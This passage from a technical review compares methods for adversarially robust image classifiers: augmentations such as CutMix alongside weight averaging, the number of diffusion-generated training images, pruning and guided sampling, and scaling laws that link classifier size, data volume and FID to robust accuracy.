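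The averaged classifier can be viewed as an ensemble of snapshots from one training run. An ensemble works best when its members are about equally good but make different mistakes. With pad-and-crop, robust overfitting begins after the learning rate drops, so each new snapshot is worse than the ones before it and makes the averaged classifier worse. With CutMix and mixup, the snapshots' robust accuracy stays steady and the averaged classifier keeps improving. Without weight averaging, CutMix's best robust accuracy was no higher than pad-and-crop's.

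The size of the gains fits this account. On CIFAR-10 with a WRN-28-10, weight averaging added 0.8 points of robust accuracy with pad-and-crop, about two with Cutout, where the model still overfits, and about three with CutMix. Averaging also worked best over a longer period with CutMix. The best decay rate with pad-and-crop was 0.9925, at which the last 92 updates make up half of the average. With CutMix it was 0.999, the highest rate tested, at which the last 693 updates make up half.

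*Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), a later version of the work, checked whether the snapshots make different mistakes. Three snapshots from a CutMix run had nearly the same robust accuracy, but each failed on an average of 888 images that the other two got right, out of 10,000 in the test set. Averaging the predictions of two separately trained CutMix classifiers raised robust accuracy by 3.8 points, to 56.35%.

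The step from averaging predictions to averaging weights is less secure, because the two are equivalent only if predictions change linearly with the weights. Rebuffi and colleagues point out that adversarially trained classifiers tend to be locally linear, but much of the evidence for this concerns small changes to the image rather than to the weights. Linearity is still a reasonable approximation for snapshots whose weights are close together.

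Compared with pad-and-crop, CutMix raised robust accuracy by 3.06 points and mixup raised it by 0.91, while AutoAugment and RandAugment lowered it. Mixup worked best when the blended image stayed close to one of the originals. Cutout and CutMix worked best with patches 20 pixels wide, which cover about 39% of the image. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that blending destroys edges and fine textures, whereas a pasted patch leaves them intact on either side of its border. Two of RandAugment's operations, inverting colours and reducing the number of colour levels, also hurt robust accuracy, which supports this explanation.

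### CutMix with photographs and DDPM images

Rebuffi and colleagues then tested CutMix with extra training images. Each table entry gives robust accuracy with pad-and-crop, then with CutMix. All the classifiers use weight averaging.

| Benchmark | Classifier | No added images (%) | 1 million DDPM images (%) | 500,000 photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10 | 54.44 → 57.50 | 60.73 → 60.73 | 63.05 → 62.06 |
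| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WRN-70-16 | 57.17 → 60.07 | 63.58 → 64.20 | 65.88 → 66.56 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WRN-28-10 | 72.56 → 76.12 | 77.37 → 78.69 | not given |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WRN-70-16 | 74.50 → 76.66 | 78.31 → 80.38 | not given |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10 | 28.75 → 30.50 | 31.23 → 32.85 | not given |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | WRN-70-16 | 30.62 → 33.24 | 33.93 → 35.28 | not given |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10 | 56.83 → 57.32 | 60.90 → 61.09 | not given |

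(These figures come from a mixture of AutoAttack's main searches and another attack. On CIFAR-10 they are within about 0.1 points of AutoAttack, but on CIFAR-100 they are up to 0.8 points higher.)

DDPM images reduce the gain from CutMix in every row, but by widely varying amounts. The gain falls from three points to zero with WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, while almost all of it remains with WRN-70-16 under ℓ2. CutMix helps little on SVHN even without DDPM images, because SVHN images often contain several digits and a pasted patch can add more.

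Rebuffi and colleagues conclude that the two methods complement each other if the classifier is large enough. The results with photographs support the size condition, since CutMix lowered the small network's score by a point and raised the large one's by 0.7. A small network already has trouble fitting so many varied images, and CutMix makes them harder to fit.

However, the evidence that CutMix improves the large network's robust accuracy under ℓ∞ is not strong. Over ten runs without added images, robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.39 points with pad-and-crop and 0.24 with CutMix. If the variation is similar with DDPM images, a gain of 0.62 points could be chance. The improvement in clean accuracy is much clearer. With DDPM images, CutMix raised it by 1.4 to 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ and by more than three points on CIFAR-100.

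### Six augmentations with EDM images

Wang and colleagues compared six augmentations on CIFAR-10, using a WRN-28-10 and one million EDM images. They did not include mixup.

| Augmentation | Clean (%) | PGD-40 (%) | Robust (%) | Change in robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pad-and-crop with flips | 91.12 | 64.61 | 63.35 | – |
| Cutout | 91.25 | 64.54 | 63.30 | −0.05 |
| IDBH | 91.08 | 64.41 | 63.24 | −0.11 |
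| RandAugment | 91.14 | 64.39 | 63.12 | −0.23 |
| AutoAugment | 91.23 | 64.07 | 62.86 | −0.49 |
| CutMix | 91.08 | 64.34 | 62.81 | −0.54 |

None of the other augmentations tested improved on simple cropping and flipping. The pad-and-crop figure appears to be the average of the five runs whose results have a standard deviation of 0.12 points, and each of the other figures seems to come from a single run. If results for the other augmentations vary by the same amount from run to run, the difference between a single run and the five-run average has a standard deviation of about 0.13 points.

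By that measure, Cutout and IDBH are indistinguishable from pad-and-crop. RandAugment is below pad-and-crop by nearly twice the expected variation, which is inconclusive. AutoAugment and CutMix are each below it by about four times the expected variation, so they probably lower robust accuracy in this recipe. This is tentative because five runs give only a rough estimate of the variation, and CutMix runs may vary more than pad-and-crop runs. Clean accuracy differs by at most 0.17 points across the table, which is well within chance variation.

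### Why the two studies disagree about CutMix

Wang and colleagues say their findings contradict earlier research, but the contradiction in robust accuracy is fairly small. With the same network and the same number of generated images, CutMix left robust accuracy unchanged in one study and lowered it by 0.54 points in the other. The clear gains with generated images came from larger networks, other datasets or the ℓ2 threat model, none of which Wang and colleagues included in their comparison of augmentations. The clean accuracy results are harder to reconcile, because CutMix added 1.4 points with DDPM images and nothing with EDM images.

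Weight averaging can't explain the difference. Both groups used it with generated images, at the same decay rate of 0.995.

Wang and colleagues report that preliminary experiments in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) suggested that the benefit of CutMix may depend on how it is implemented. Implementations can draw the patch size from different distributions, and they can paste generated patches into real images or keep the two sources apart. CutMix also spreads a label over two classes, which may smooth the labels too much when combined with the label smoothing that Wang and colleagues already use.

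Pang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with one million DDPM images and no CutMix. It reached 61.51% robust accuracy after 400 epochs, compared with 60.73% after 800 epochs for the classifier Rebuffi and colleagues trained with CutMix. Pang and colleagues also replaced the Kullback–Leibler term in the loss with a squared error, so the comparison shows only that CutMix isn't necessary for a good result.

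The generator may also matter. The DDPM classifier had 85.97% clean accuracy before CutMix, and the EDM classifier had 91.12%. Better images and more accurate labels may already have given the EDM classifier the improvement that CutMix gave the weaker DDPM classifier.

Training length probably contributes too. Each real image appeared about 240 times in the 800-epoch runs of Rebuffi and colleagues, and half as often in the 400-epoch runs of Wang and colleagues. The shorter runs had less repetition for an augmentation to offset and gave the classifier less time to learn from harder images. Robust overfitting was already absent with one million EDM images, so CutMix had no late decline in robustness to prevent, and its usual advantage under weight averaging should largely disappear.

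Training WRN-70-16 on EDM images with and without CutMix, for 400 and 2,000 epochs, would distinguish between most of these explanations. Until someone does this, cropping and flipping are the sensible default with EDM images. CutMix is still worth trying with a large network or against ℓ2 attacks.

### How much variety an augmentation can add

With four pixels of padding there are 81 possible crops, and flipping doubles that to 162 versions of each image. In 400 epochs on real images alone, each image appears 400 times, so versions repeat. CutMix helps because it can produce a practically unlimited number of combinations.

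When training uses generated images, there is less repetition for augmentation to reduce. In the comparison of six augmentations, each generated image appeared only about 14 times, and cropping and flipping were enough to make nearly every appearance different. In the record run of Wang and colleagues with 50 million images, each one appeared fewer than twice on average, so augmentation could hardly make the data less repetitive.

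Augmentation also provides a more limited kind of variety. In an earlier version of Gowal's nearest-neighbour test, Rebuffi and colleagues found that 94% of Cutout images and 84% of CutMix images were closest to a training image, compared with 22% of DDPM images.

However, these recipes still repeat the real images many times. One could apply CutMix only to the real images in each batch, which would add variety where repetition is greatest. Strong augmentation may also help with small generated sets, because Wang and colleagues still found severe robust overfitting with 50,000 and 100,000 generated images, but they compared augmentations only with one million.

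### IDBH and the right level of difficulty

IDBH was the most likely of the six to succeed, because its designers chose it for robustness. It works well on real images alone. In *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023), a ResNet-18 trained with IDBH on CIFAR-10 lost less than 0.8 points of robust accuracy between its best and last checkpoints. Rice and colleagues saw a drop of about eight points with ordinary augmentation, though their network and attack were slightly different.

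Li, Qiu and Spratling (2023) explain in *AROID* that IDBH aims for diverse augmentations that make images harder to learn, but only up to a point. Images that are too hard for the network reduce overfitting but also lower both clean and robust accuracy. The best level of difficulty therefore depends on the network and the training settings.

This is a good explanation for why IDBH doesn't help with generated images. A search on 50,000 photographs selects an augmentation hard enough to counter severe overfitting, which a classifier trained on a million extra images doesn't need. Repeating the search with generated images would take a lot of computation. IDBH's search took 412 hours on an A100 GPU for a small network on CIFAR-10, because each candidate augmentation required a full adversarial training run.

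AROID cuts this to nine hours. A second network chooses the changes for each image while the robust classifier trains. One part of its objective, which the program maximises, is

[ L(x̂′) − L(x̂) ] − λ · [ L_ord(x̂) − L_ord(x) ]

Here x is the original image, x̂ is the augmented image, and x̂′ is the augmented image after an attack. L is the robust classifier's loss, and L_ord is the loss of an ordinary classifier trained without augmentation. The first bracket rewards changes that make the image more vulnerable to attack. The second penalises changes that make it hard to recognise even without an attack, and a larger λ gives milder augmentation. A separate term keeps the choices diverse. Since this objective adapts as the classifier trains, it could in principle lead to milder changes when generated images are plentiful. Li and colleagues report that AROID outperforms competing augmentations,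 including IDBH, on several datasets and networks, so it is a natural candidate for the same test with EDM images.

### Stylized images and common corruptions

*Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) addresses common corruptions such as noise and blur, not adversarial attacks. Its method repaints some of the EDM images in the style of paintings, which replaces their textures but keeps the shapes.

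Here too, the benefits of augmentation and generated images partly overlap. On CIFAR-100, generated images raised accuracy on corrupted test images by 3.1 points with basic augmentation, but by only 1.2 points with TrivialAugment, which applies one randomly chosen change to each image. Some combinations still worked well. Generated images, stylization and TrivialAugment together reached 71.6% accuracy, compared with 48.8% for the baseline.

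Adding mixup and CutMix to that combination lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 2.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.5 points on CIFAR-10, even though the program never mixed a real image with a generated one. Keeping the two sources apart therefore didn't make CutMix helpful there, but it might in adversarial training, where the classifier, the loss and the test are all different.

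## Number of generated images and diminishing returns

The first million generated images raise robust accuracy far more than the next 49 million. The later images add more when the classifier trains longer, because a short run never uses most of a large set.

### Set size with the amount of training fixed

Wang and colleagues studied robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 by training WRN-28-10 models for 400 epochs. The same runs show how robust accuracy depends on the size of the generated set. Each run draws 14 million generated images, counting repeats, so it uses at most 14 million distinct images even if the set is larger. The table gives the robust accuracy of each run's best checkpoint.

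| Generated images | Most that a run can use | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 84.55 | 54.37 |
| 50,000 | all | 86.15 | 55.71 |
| 100,000 | all | 88.20 | 58.85 |
| 200,000 | all | 89.71 | 59.91 |
| 500,000 | all | 90.76 | 62.76 |
| 1 million | all | 91.13 | 63.35 |
| 5 million | all | 91.15 | 64.05 |
| 10 million | all | 91.25 | 64.19 |
| 20 million | 14 million | 91.17 | 64.27 |
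| 50 million | 14 million | 91.24 | 64.53 |

The first million images add 9.0 points of robust accuracy, and the next 49 million add 1.2. Clean accuracy stops rising at about one million. Beyond five million, each gain in robust accuracy is small enough to be due to chance. But accuracy against PGD-40 also rises at every step, from 64.88% to 65.35% overall, so the slow improvement is probably real.

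Generated images seem to be slightly less useful than the same number of real ones. In *Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation*, Nieth, Altstidl and colleagues (2024) trained a WRN-28-10 on 50,000 EDM images alone and reached 53.32% robust accuracy, compared with 54.19% from CIFAR-10's 50,000 real images. Doubling the number of EDM images to 100,000 raised robust accuracy to 56.34%, above the result with real images.

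### Draws and distinct images

With 14 million draws, most of a set of 50 million images is never used. The number of distinct images depends on how the program draws them. If it goes through the whole shuffled set before repeating an image, the runs with 20 million and 50 million images both use 14 million distinct images, so they are the same experiment with different samples. If it draws each image independently, a set of N million yields about N(1 − e^(−14/N)) million distinct images, which is 10.1 million from the set of 20 million and 12.2 million from the set of 50 million. Either way, the 0.26-point gap between these two runs is probably mostly noise.

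Even with an unlimited supply, this run would use only 14 million images, so its robust accuracy would probably stay near 64.5%. The plateau at the end of the table therefore can't show that more images are useless.

The same WRN-28-10 reached 67.31% with 20 million images when it trained for six times as long with larger batches, so its small size, which Wang and colleagues suspected, cannot be the main limit here either.

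### Larger sets in longer runs

If training length is the limit, a larger set should help more in a longer run. Wang and colleagues didn't set out to test this, but several of their WRN-28-10 runs differ only in the size of the generated set. The brackets show the average number of uses per image, calculated from the number of epochs and the share of real images (30% in the first three rows and 20% in the last two).

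| Epochs | Batch size | Smaller set | Larger set | Robust, smaller → larger (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 512 | 1 million (14) | 5 million (2.8) | 63.35 → 64.05 | 0.70 |
| 800 | 1,024 | 1 million (28) | 5 million (5.6) | 63.96 → 65.40 | 1.44 |
| 400 | 512 | 5 million (2.8) | 20 million (0.7) | 64.05 → 64.27 | 0.22 |
| 1,600 | 2,048 | 5 million (12.8) | 20 million (3.2) | 66.34 → 67.14 | 0.80 |
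| 1,600 | 2,048 | 20 million (3.2) | 50 million (1.3) | 67.14 → 67.17 | 0.03 |

Going from one million to five million images adds twice as much robust accuracy in the 800-epoch runs as in the 400-epoch runs. Going from five million to 20 million adds more than three times as much in the 1,600-epoch runs. Both increases are larger than run-to-run variation would normally produce, but batch size also changed, so training length may not fully explain them.

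The gains from a larger set follow the number of uses per image more closely than the size of the set. When images in the smaller set appear about three times each, a larger set adds little or nothing. It adds 0.7 to 0.8 points when they appear 13 or 14 times, and 1.4 points when they appear 28 times. For a WRN-28-10, a set about a third as large as the number of images drawn during training therefore seems nearly as good as an unlimited one. Five comparisons are weak evidence for a general rule, and a larger network may memorise images after fewer repeats.

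The record-setting WRN-70-16 training run in 2023 drew 80 million samples from a set of 50 million generated images, an average of 1.6 draws per image. If the draws were independent, about a fifth of the images were never used. By the rule above, about 27 million images would have worked almost as well.

More training on those 50 million images could still improve robustness. Wu and colleagues later trained their vision transformer on the same set for 10,000 epochs, and its robust accuracy rose by 2.8 points between roughly the second and ninth passes through the set.

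### Runs where the set and the training grew together

The best-known evidence for very large generated sets comes from runs that also trained for longer. Gowal and colleagues increased the number of DDPM images from one million to 100 million and the training length from 400 epochs to 2,000. Robust accuracy rose from 60.73% to 63.38% with WRN-28-10 and from 63.58% to 66.10% with WRN-70-16. A run of 2,000 epochs processes 100 million images in total, including the real ones, so neither classifier can have trained on the whole generated set.

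Longer training could explain most of these gains of about 2.5 points. With a fixed set of 20 million EDM images, Wang and colleagues gained 3.5 points from the same increase from 400 to 2,000 epochs. The large DDPM set was probably still necessary, because training that long on the set of one million would have repeated each image dozens of times. But nothing in the results suggests it needed 100 million images.

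Extra images are also an inefficient substitute for better ones. A WRN-28-10 trained for 400 epochs on one million EDM images reached 63.35%, practically the same as with 100 million DDPM images and five times as much training.

Wang and colleagues have three WRN-70-16 results in which both the set and the training grew:

| Generated images | Epochs | Batch size | Average uses of each | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
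|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 400 | 512 | 14 | 91.98 | 65.54 |
| 5 million | 800 | 512 | 6.4 | 92.58 | 67.92 |
| 50 million | 2,000 | 1,024 | 1.6 | 93.25 | 70.69 |

Over similar steps, the WRN-28-10 went from 63.35% to 65.53% and then 67.17%. The two networks gained about equally from the first step (2.4 points for the larger and 2.2 for the smaller), but the larger one gained 2.8 points from the second and the smaller one only 1.6. Classifier capacity therefore seems to matter, but only in runs much longer than 400 epochs.

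Combining a larger set with longer training also helped in other settings. Going from one million to 50 million images added about 3.7 points for both networks under the ℓ2 threat model. On CIFAR-100 it added 3.2 points with WRN-28-10 and 4.0 with WRN-70-16, and on SVHN it added 2.2 points with WRN-28-10.

Gowal and colleagues also trained on generated images alone and varied how many they used. More images generally improved robust accuracy with both DDPM and BigGAN, although even a million BigGAN images gave lower robust accuracy than CIFAR-10's 50,000 real images.

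### Pruning a generated set

Some generated images may teach a classifier much more than others, in which case a well-chosen million could replace several million. Nieth and colleagues tested this with a score called dynamic uncertainty. Let p_k be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class of an attacked image at epoch k. The score is

U = average over k of SD( p_(k−9), …, p_k )

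where SD is the standard deviation over a sliding window of ten epochs. An image scores low if the classifier's confidence in it hardly changes from one epoch to the next, and pruning removes the low scorers.

Computing the score directly requires training on every image, which the score is meant to avoid. Nieth and colleagues therefore computed it only for 100,000 generated images and CIFAR-10's own images. They gave every other image the average score of its nearest neighbours among these. Under the ℓ∞ threat model, they measured nearness using features from a network built to detect copied images.

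They took two million images at random from the five million of Wang and colleagues, kept half, and trained a WRN-28-10 by the same recipe:

| Choice of the million | Clean, ℓ∞ (%) | Robust, ℓ∞ (%) | Clean, ℓ2 (%) | Robust, ℓ2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at random | 90.86 | 63.13 | 94.20 | 80.79 |
| highest scores overall | 91.22 | 62.29 | 94.37 | 80.89 |
| highest scores in each class | 90.50 | 63.56 | 94.22 | 81.28 |

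Choosing the highest-scoring images within each class improved robustness over random choice by 0.43 points under ℓ∞ and 0.49 under ℓ2. The ℓ∞ gain is about two and a half times the expected variation between two runs, so it may well be real, but clean accuracy fell by 0.36 points. Choosing the highest-scoring images regardless of class gave lower ℓ∞ robustness than random choice, perhaps because some classes tend to score higher, leaving too few images of the others.

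Even if the gain is real, this kind of pruning doesn't seem to save any computation. Training takes just as long because the length of an epoch stays the same, and the discarded images still have to be generated first. The natural alternative is to train on all two million images, but Nieth and colleagues don't report that run. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale between their random million (63.13%) and Wang and colleagues' five million (64.05%) suggests it would reach about 63.5%, almost exactly what pruning achieved.

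If the run with a random million images was equally long, it also provides the unfiltered comparison that Wang and colleagues lacked for their filtered million. In that case, the filter made little difference under ℓ∞, where the filtered million gave 63.35%, and going from one million to five million unfiltered images adds about 0.9 points. Under ℓ2, the random million did 0.8 points better than the filtered million, so the filter may even hurt there.

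Choosing which images to train on matters much more when images are scarce. When Nieth and colleagues dropped a random quarter of CIFAR-10's own images, robust accuracy under ℓ∞ fell by 6.6 points, but it fell by only 1.6 when they dropped the lowest-scoring quarter. Losing any particular image hardly matters for a classifier that trains on a million or more. Sehwag and colleagues gained very little by selecting among millions of DDPM images.

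The method of estimating scores from neighbours is also rather crude. Nieth and colleagues checked it on a set of 50,000 generated images, for which they could compute the true scores:

| Images dropped | By true score, robust (%) | By estimated score, robust (%) | At random, robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.26 | 50.39 | 47.95 |
| 50% | 48.52 | 42.11 | 45.37 |

The estimated scores did worse than random choice at 50% pruning, the share they dropped from the set of two million. Averaging over neighbours pulls every estimate towards the mean, which hides the extreme images that are most important to find when pruning. True scores still beat random choice by about three points, so better estimates might be worthwhile for small sets.

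### Guiding the generator towards more useful images

Instead of discarding images afterwards, Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, change the generator's sampling so that fewer images are needed. They start from the Gaussian model with two classes centred on μ and −μ, and suppose that the generated classes are centred on cμ and −cμ. A value of c above 1 moves the classes further apart than they really are. With n real examples, d coordinates and perturbations of up to ε per coordinate, they prove under certain conditions that

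(288 n / c) · ε² · √(d/n)

generated examples are enough for an expected robust error of at most 0.1%. Doubling c halves the number needed. In simulations with the smaller of two sample sizes, c = 1.5 gave 76.0% robust accuracy, compared with 68.4% from the true distribution.

The theorem assumes that the generator is given the direction of μ, but a learner may have too few real examples to determine it. A generator trained on those examples would exaggerate its errors along with the true difference between the classes. The result is better read as a reason to prefer clearly distinguishable images than as an estimate of how much a real generator could reduce the number of images needed.

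To generate such images, Ouyang and colleagues add a contrastive loss to the sampler. For an image a with a partner p in the same batch, one version of the loss is

−log [ g(a, p) / Σ_k g(a, k) ], with g(a, k) = exp( f(a) · f(k) / τ )

where f(a) is a list of features, k runs over the other images in the batch, and τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between near and distant images. The loss is low when a resembles its partner and differs from the rest. At each denoising step, the program adds a multiple of the loss's gradient to the estimated noise, so removing the noise also pushes the images apart. The diffusion network itself needs no retraining.

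The experiments tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a WRN-28-10, using both DDPM's sampler and the faster DDIM sampler. The table shows average robust accuracy over three runs, with standard deviations between 0.06 and 0.28 points.

| Sampler | 50,000 images (%) | 200,000 images (%) | 1 million images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM | 56.29 | 57.83 | 59.85 |
| DDIM with guidance | 56.60 | 58.24 | 59.99 |
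| DDPM | 56.30 | 58.28 | 59.03 |
| DDPM with guidance | 56.18 | 58.62 | 59.74 |

Guidance adds 0.3 points on average. It is slightly worse with DDPM and 50,000 images, although Ouyang and colleagues describe it as better at every set size. Increasing the set from 200,000 to one million images added 2.0 points with plain DDIM and 0.75 with plain DDPM, so guidance replaces only a modest number of extra images. On a dataset of traffic signs, DDPM images raised robust accuracy from 46.03% to 56.01%, and guidance added another 0.26 points, about one standard deviation.

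The case for guidance has also weakened since 2022. Guidance was meant to get more out of each image because DDPM is slow, and EDM is much faster. It would also need care with a class-conditional generator. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that guidance sometimes changes what an image shows. This does no harm if a classifier labels the finished image, but the label will be wrong if it is the class requested from the generator.

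### Recent work on selection

Later work on selection has mostly moved away from choosing among millions of finished images. *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (2025) uses a diffusion model to make altered versions of selected training images, and finds that augmenting about 30% of CIFAR-10 (15,000 images) works best for a ResNet-18. It contrasts this with earlier methods that generate 10 to 30 times as many images as the original dataset. Its results are for ordinary training, which needs far less data than adversarial training, so they don't imply that 15,000 images would be enough for a robust classifier. Images with a lower FID didn't always help more, because some of them were too similar to the originals.

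Most work on robust classifiers still uses large, unselected sets of generated images, including the 2026 experiments in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*.

Attacking only selected images is a more promising way to save computation, since the attack steps take up most of the training time. The method in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) attacks only the quarter of each batch closest to the classifier's decision boundary, which roughly halves the computation spent on PGD. On CIFAR-10, the paper reports 40.25% accuracy against PGD-40, compared with 38.02% when every image is attacked and 30.23% when a random quarter is attacked.

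These accuracies are low compared with the 55.66% that Wang and colleagues' WRN-28-10 reached against the same attack when trained without generated images. The method has yet to be shown to work with a strong training recipe and against AutoAttack. If it does, the time saved could be used for more draws, which a classifier with 50 million images available needs more than it needs a larger set.

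## Scaling laws for classifier size, number of images and image quality

In the record results, classifier size, the number of images and the generator often changed together. Bartoldson and colleagues separated their effects by training more than 230 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and fitting a scaling law, a formula that predicts a classifier's loss from its size, the number of training images and the images' FID. They used the law to find a better balance between classifier size and the number of training images, which worked well when they tested it. They also used it to estimate how far the present method could go with unlimited computation, but that estimate is much less certain.

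### The training runs

The eight classifiers were WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million parameters. They trained on generated images only, from seven sources of very different quality:

| Generator | Sampling steps | FID | Largest training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | 5 | 35.54 | 30 million |
| EDM | 6 | 14.26 | 30 million |
| EDM | 7 | 6.79 | 100 million |
| EDM | 10 | 2.48 | 30 million |
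| EDM | 20 | 1.82 | 100 million |
| PFGM++ | 18 | 1.76 | 100 million |
| Discriminator Guidance | 20 | 1.65 | 100 million |

Every source provided training sets of 5, 10 and 30 million images, and the four larger sources also provided sets of 70 and 100 million. Pairing these 29 training sets with the eight classifiers gives 232 combinations. Training followed the recipe of Wang and colleagues, except that the learning rate and batch size depended on the number of images. Runs with up to 10 million images used a batch size of 1,024 and a learning rate of 0.3, and runs with more images used a batch size of 2,048 and a learning rate of 0.2.

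Each image appeared about once in training, so the number of images also measures the length of training. After training, Bartoldson and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 test images with PGD-40 to reduce the gap between the true class's score and the highest score of any other class. They recorded the classifier's accuracy and TRADES loss on the attacked images. Accuracy against this attack is typically about one point higher than against AutoAttack.

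### The formula

For a classifier with N parameters trained on D images, the predicted loss is

L = A / N^α + B′ / D^β + E′

The first term shrinks as the classifier grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. E′ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large classifier and infinitely many images from the same generator. Image quality enters through two of the constants:

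B′ = B · (1 + FID)^ζ and E′ = E · (1 + FID)^ε

The fitted exponents are 0.24 for α, 0.23 for β, −0.28 for ζ and 0.16 for ε, and the other fitted values are 0.48 for E, 6.69 for A and 9.89 for B. Worse images raise the irreducible loss E′, because ε is positive, and lower B′, the part of the loss that more images can remove, because ζ is negative. At an FID of 1.82, E′ is 0.57 and B′ is 7.4. At an FID of 6.79, E′ rises to 0.67 and B′ falls to 5.6, so adding more of these poorer images can reduce the loss by less.

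Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the five main constants to the 40 runs on Discriminator Guidance images, then fitted ε and ζ to runs on three of the EDM sets. The formula predicted the losses well for two held-out sources, six-step EDM and PFGM++. It works poorly for the worst images, which have an FID of 35.54, and it underestimates the loss of very small classifiers trained on many good images. The main fit therefore excludes runs in which a classifier with fewer than 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million images with an FID below 10. Including them changes the constants only slightly.

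### A worked prediction

To convert loss into accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their Discriminator Guidance runs:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

For a classifier with 267 million parameters, the size of WRN-70-16, trained on 100 million images with an FID of 1.82, the classifier term is 0.064, the image term is 0.107 and E′ is 0.567. The total loss is 0.737, which corresponds to 70.5% accuracy under the PGD attack. The next table shows the formula's results when one or more inputs change.

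| Classifier and images | Predicted accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|
| 267 million parameters, 100 million images, FID 1.82 | 70.5 |
| twice the parameters | 71.2 |
| twice the images | 71.7 |
| same classifier and number of images, FID 0 | 74.3 |
| unlimited parameters and images, FID 1.82 | 83.3 |
| unlimited parameters and images, FID 0 | 89.8 |

Doubling either the number of images or the number of parameters doubles the computation, but doubling the images adds 1.2 points and doubling the parameters adds 0.7. A perfect generator would add 3.8 points with no extra training. Most of the remaining loss is in E′, which only better images can reduce.

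The 1.2-point gain comes from training twice as long on new images. Wang and colleagues showed in long runs that a larger image set can add almost nothing without longer training.

### Two other ways to fit the results

Bartoldson and colleagues checked their conclusions with two other methods. The simpler one, Approach 1, ignores FID. It finds the run with the lowest loss for each amount of computation, then fits power laws to the sizes of the best classifiers and training sets. With PFGM++ images, the best classifier size grows as computation to the power of 0.56 and the best number of images as computation to the power of 0.43, so both should grow at similar rates. With five-step EDM images, the powers are 0.73 and 0.27, so when the images are bad, extra computation is better used on a larger classifier than on more images.

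Approach 3 uses a more complicated formula that fits even the worst images:

L = A / N^α + ( B / D + (Q · FID)^(κ/β) )^β + E′

(Its constants differ from those above, and its E′ depends on FID slightly differently.) As D grows, B/D shrinks until the FID term dominates, and more images then stop helping. With the published constants, the two terms are equal at about 300,000 images for an FID of 35.54, 30 million for an FID of 6.79 and one billion for an FID of 1.82. The last number is very rough, because a small change in the constants changes it a lot, but it suggests that sets much larger than today's would still help if they came from a good generator.

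### Dividing a fixed budget

Training takes about 7822 · N · D arithmetic operations, or FLOPs. The usual estimate for language models is 6 · N · D. The constant is much larger here because a convolution applies each of its weights at many positions in the image, and because every image goes through ten attack steps.

With a fixed budget, the product N · D is also fixed, so a classifier that is 1% larger can train on about 1% fewer images. The best split is the point where such an exchange no longer changes the loss, which happens when

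α · A / N^α = β · B′ / D^β

Since α and β are almost equal, the classifier term and the image term should be about equal. For the 2023 record classifier of Wang and colleagues, which had 267 million parameters and processed 100 million images, the terms are 0.064 and 0.107, so the classifier was too large and saw too few images. With the rounded constants, the best split of its budget of about 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs is roughly 95 million parameters and 280 million images. All three approaches imply that the classifier was too large.

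According to the formula, the better split would have raised accuracy by only about 0.4 points with images of the same quality, or reached the same loss with about 21% less computation. Bartoldson and colleagues did match the record with 20% less. The larger practical benefit is that a smaller classifier takes less computation to use after training. They also calculate that a classifier half the optimal size needs only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss, though it must train on about 2.2 times as many images.

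They tested these recommendations by training new classifiers, with one real image for every seven generated ones in most runs. WRN-82-8, with 79 million parameters, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, 0.9 points above the 2023 record, with the same training budget. According to LLNL, the US national laboratory where they work, it was three times smaller than the 2023 classifier and was trained on three times more data. Among the sizes they tried at this budget, larger classifiers had lower robust accuracy. With a bigger budget, they trained WRN-94-16, which set the 2024 record.

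The table compares these results with the formula. The predictions use an FID of 1.82 for the first row and 1.76 for the others, with one point subtracted to convert from PGD to AutoAttack. The number of images for WRN-82-8 follows from its budget.

| Classifier | Parameters | Images processed | Predicted (%) | Measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 (2023 record) | 267 million | 100 million | 69.5 | 70.69 |
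| WRN-82-8 | 79 million | about 340 million | 69.9 | 71.59 |
| WRN-94-16 | 366 million | 500 million | 72.4 | 73.71 |

All three classifiers did 1.2 to 1.6 points better than predicted. The real images in their batches probably helped, since the formula describes training without any, and rounding in the published constants can shift a prediction by about a point. The differences between classifiers are a better test of the formula. It predicts that WRN-94-16 should beat the 2023 record by 2.9 points, and the actual margin was 3.0. For WRN-82-8, it predicts a gain of 0.4 or 0.5 points, and the measured gain was 0.9. These predictions are good given that the formula's main fit left out classifiers this small trained on so many good images.

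### How high robust accuracy could go

Further progress through computation alone looks slow. The 73.71% record took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The formula predicts that ten times as much computation, divided well between classifier size and number of images, would add about 2.4 points, and another tenfold increase would add 1.8. At 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 7,000 times the computation used for the record, it predicts 80% accuracy with PFGM++ images.

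Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs even with unlimited images of perfect quality. That is about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest GPUs available in 2024. They conclude that progress needs better algorithms and architectures.

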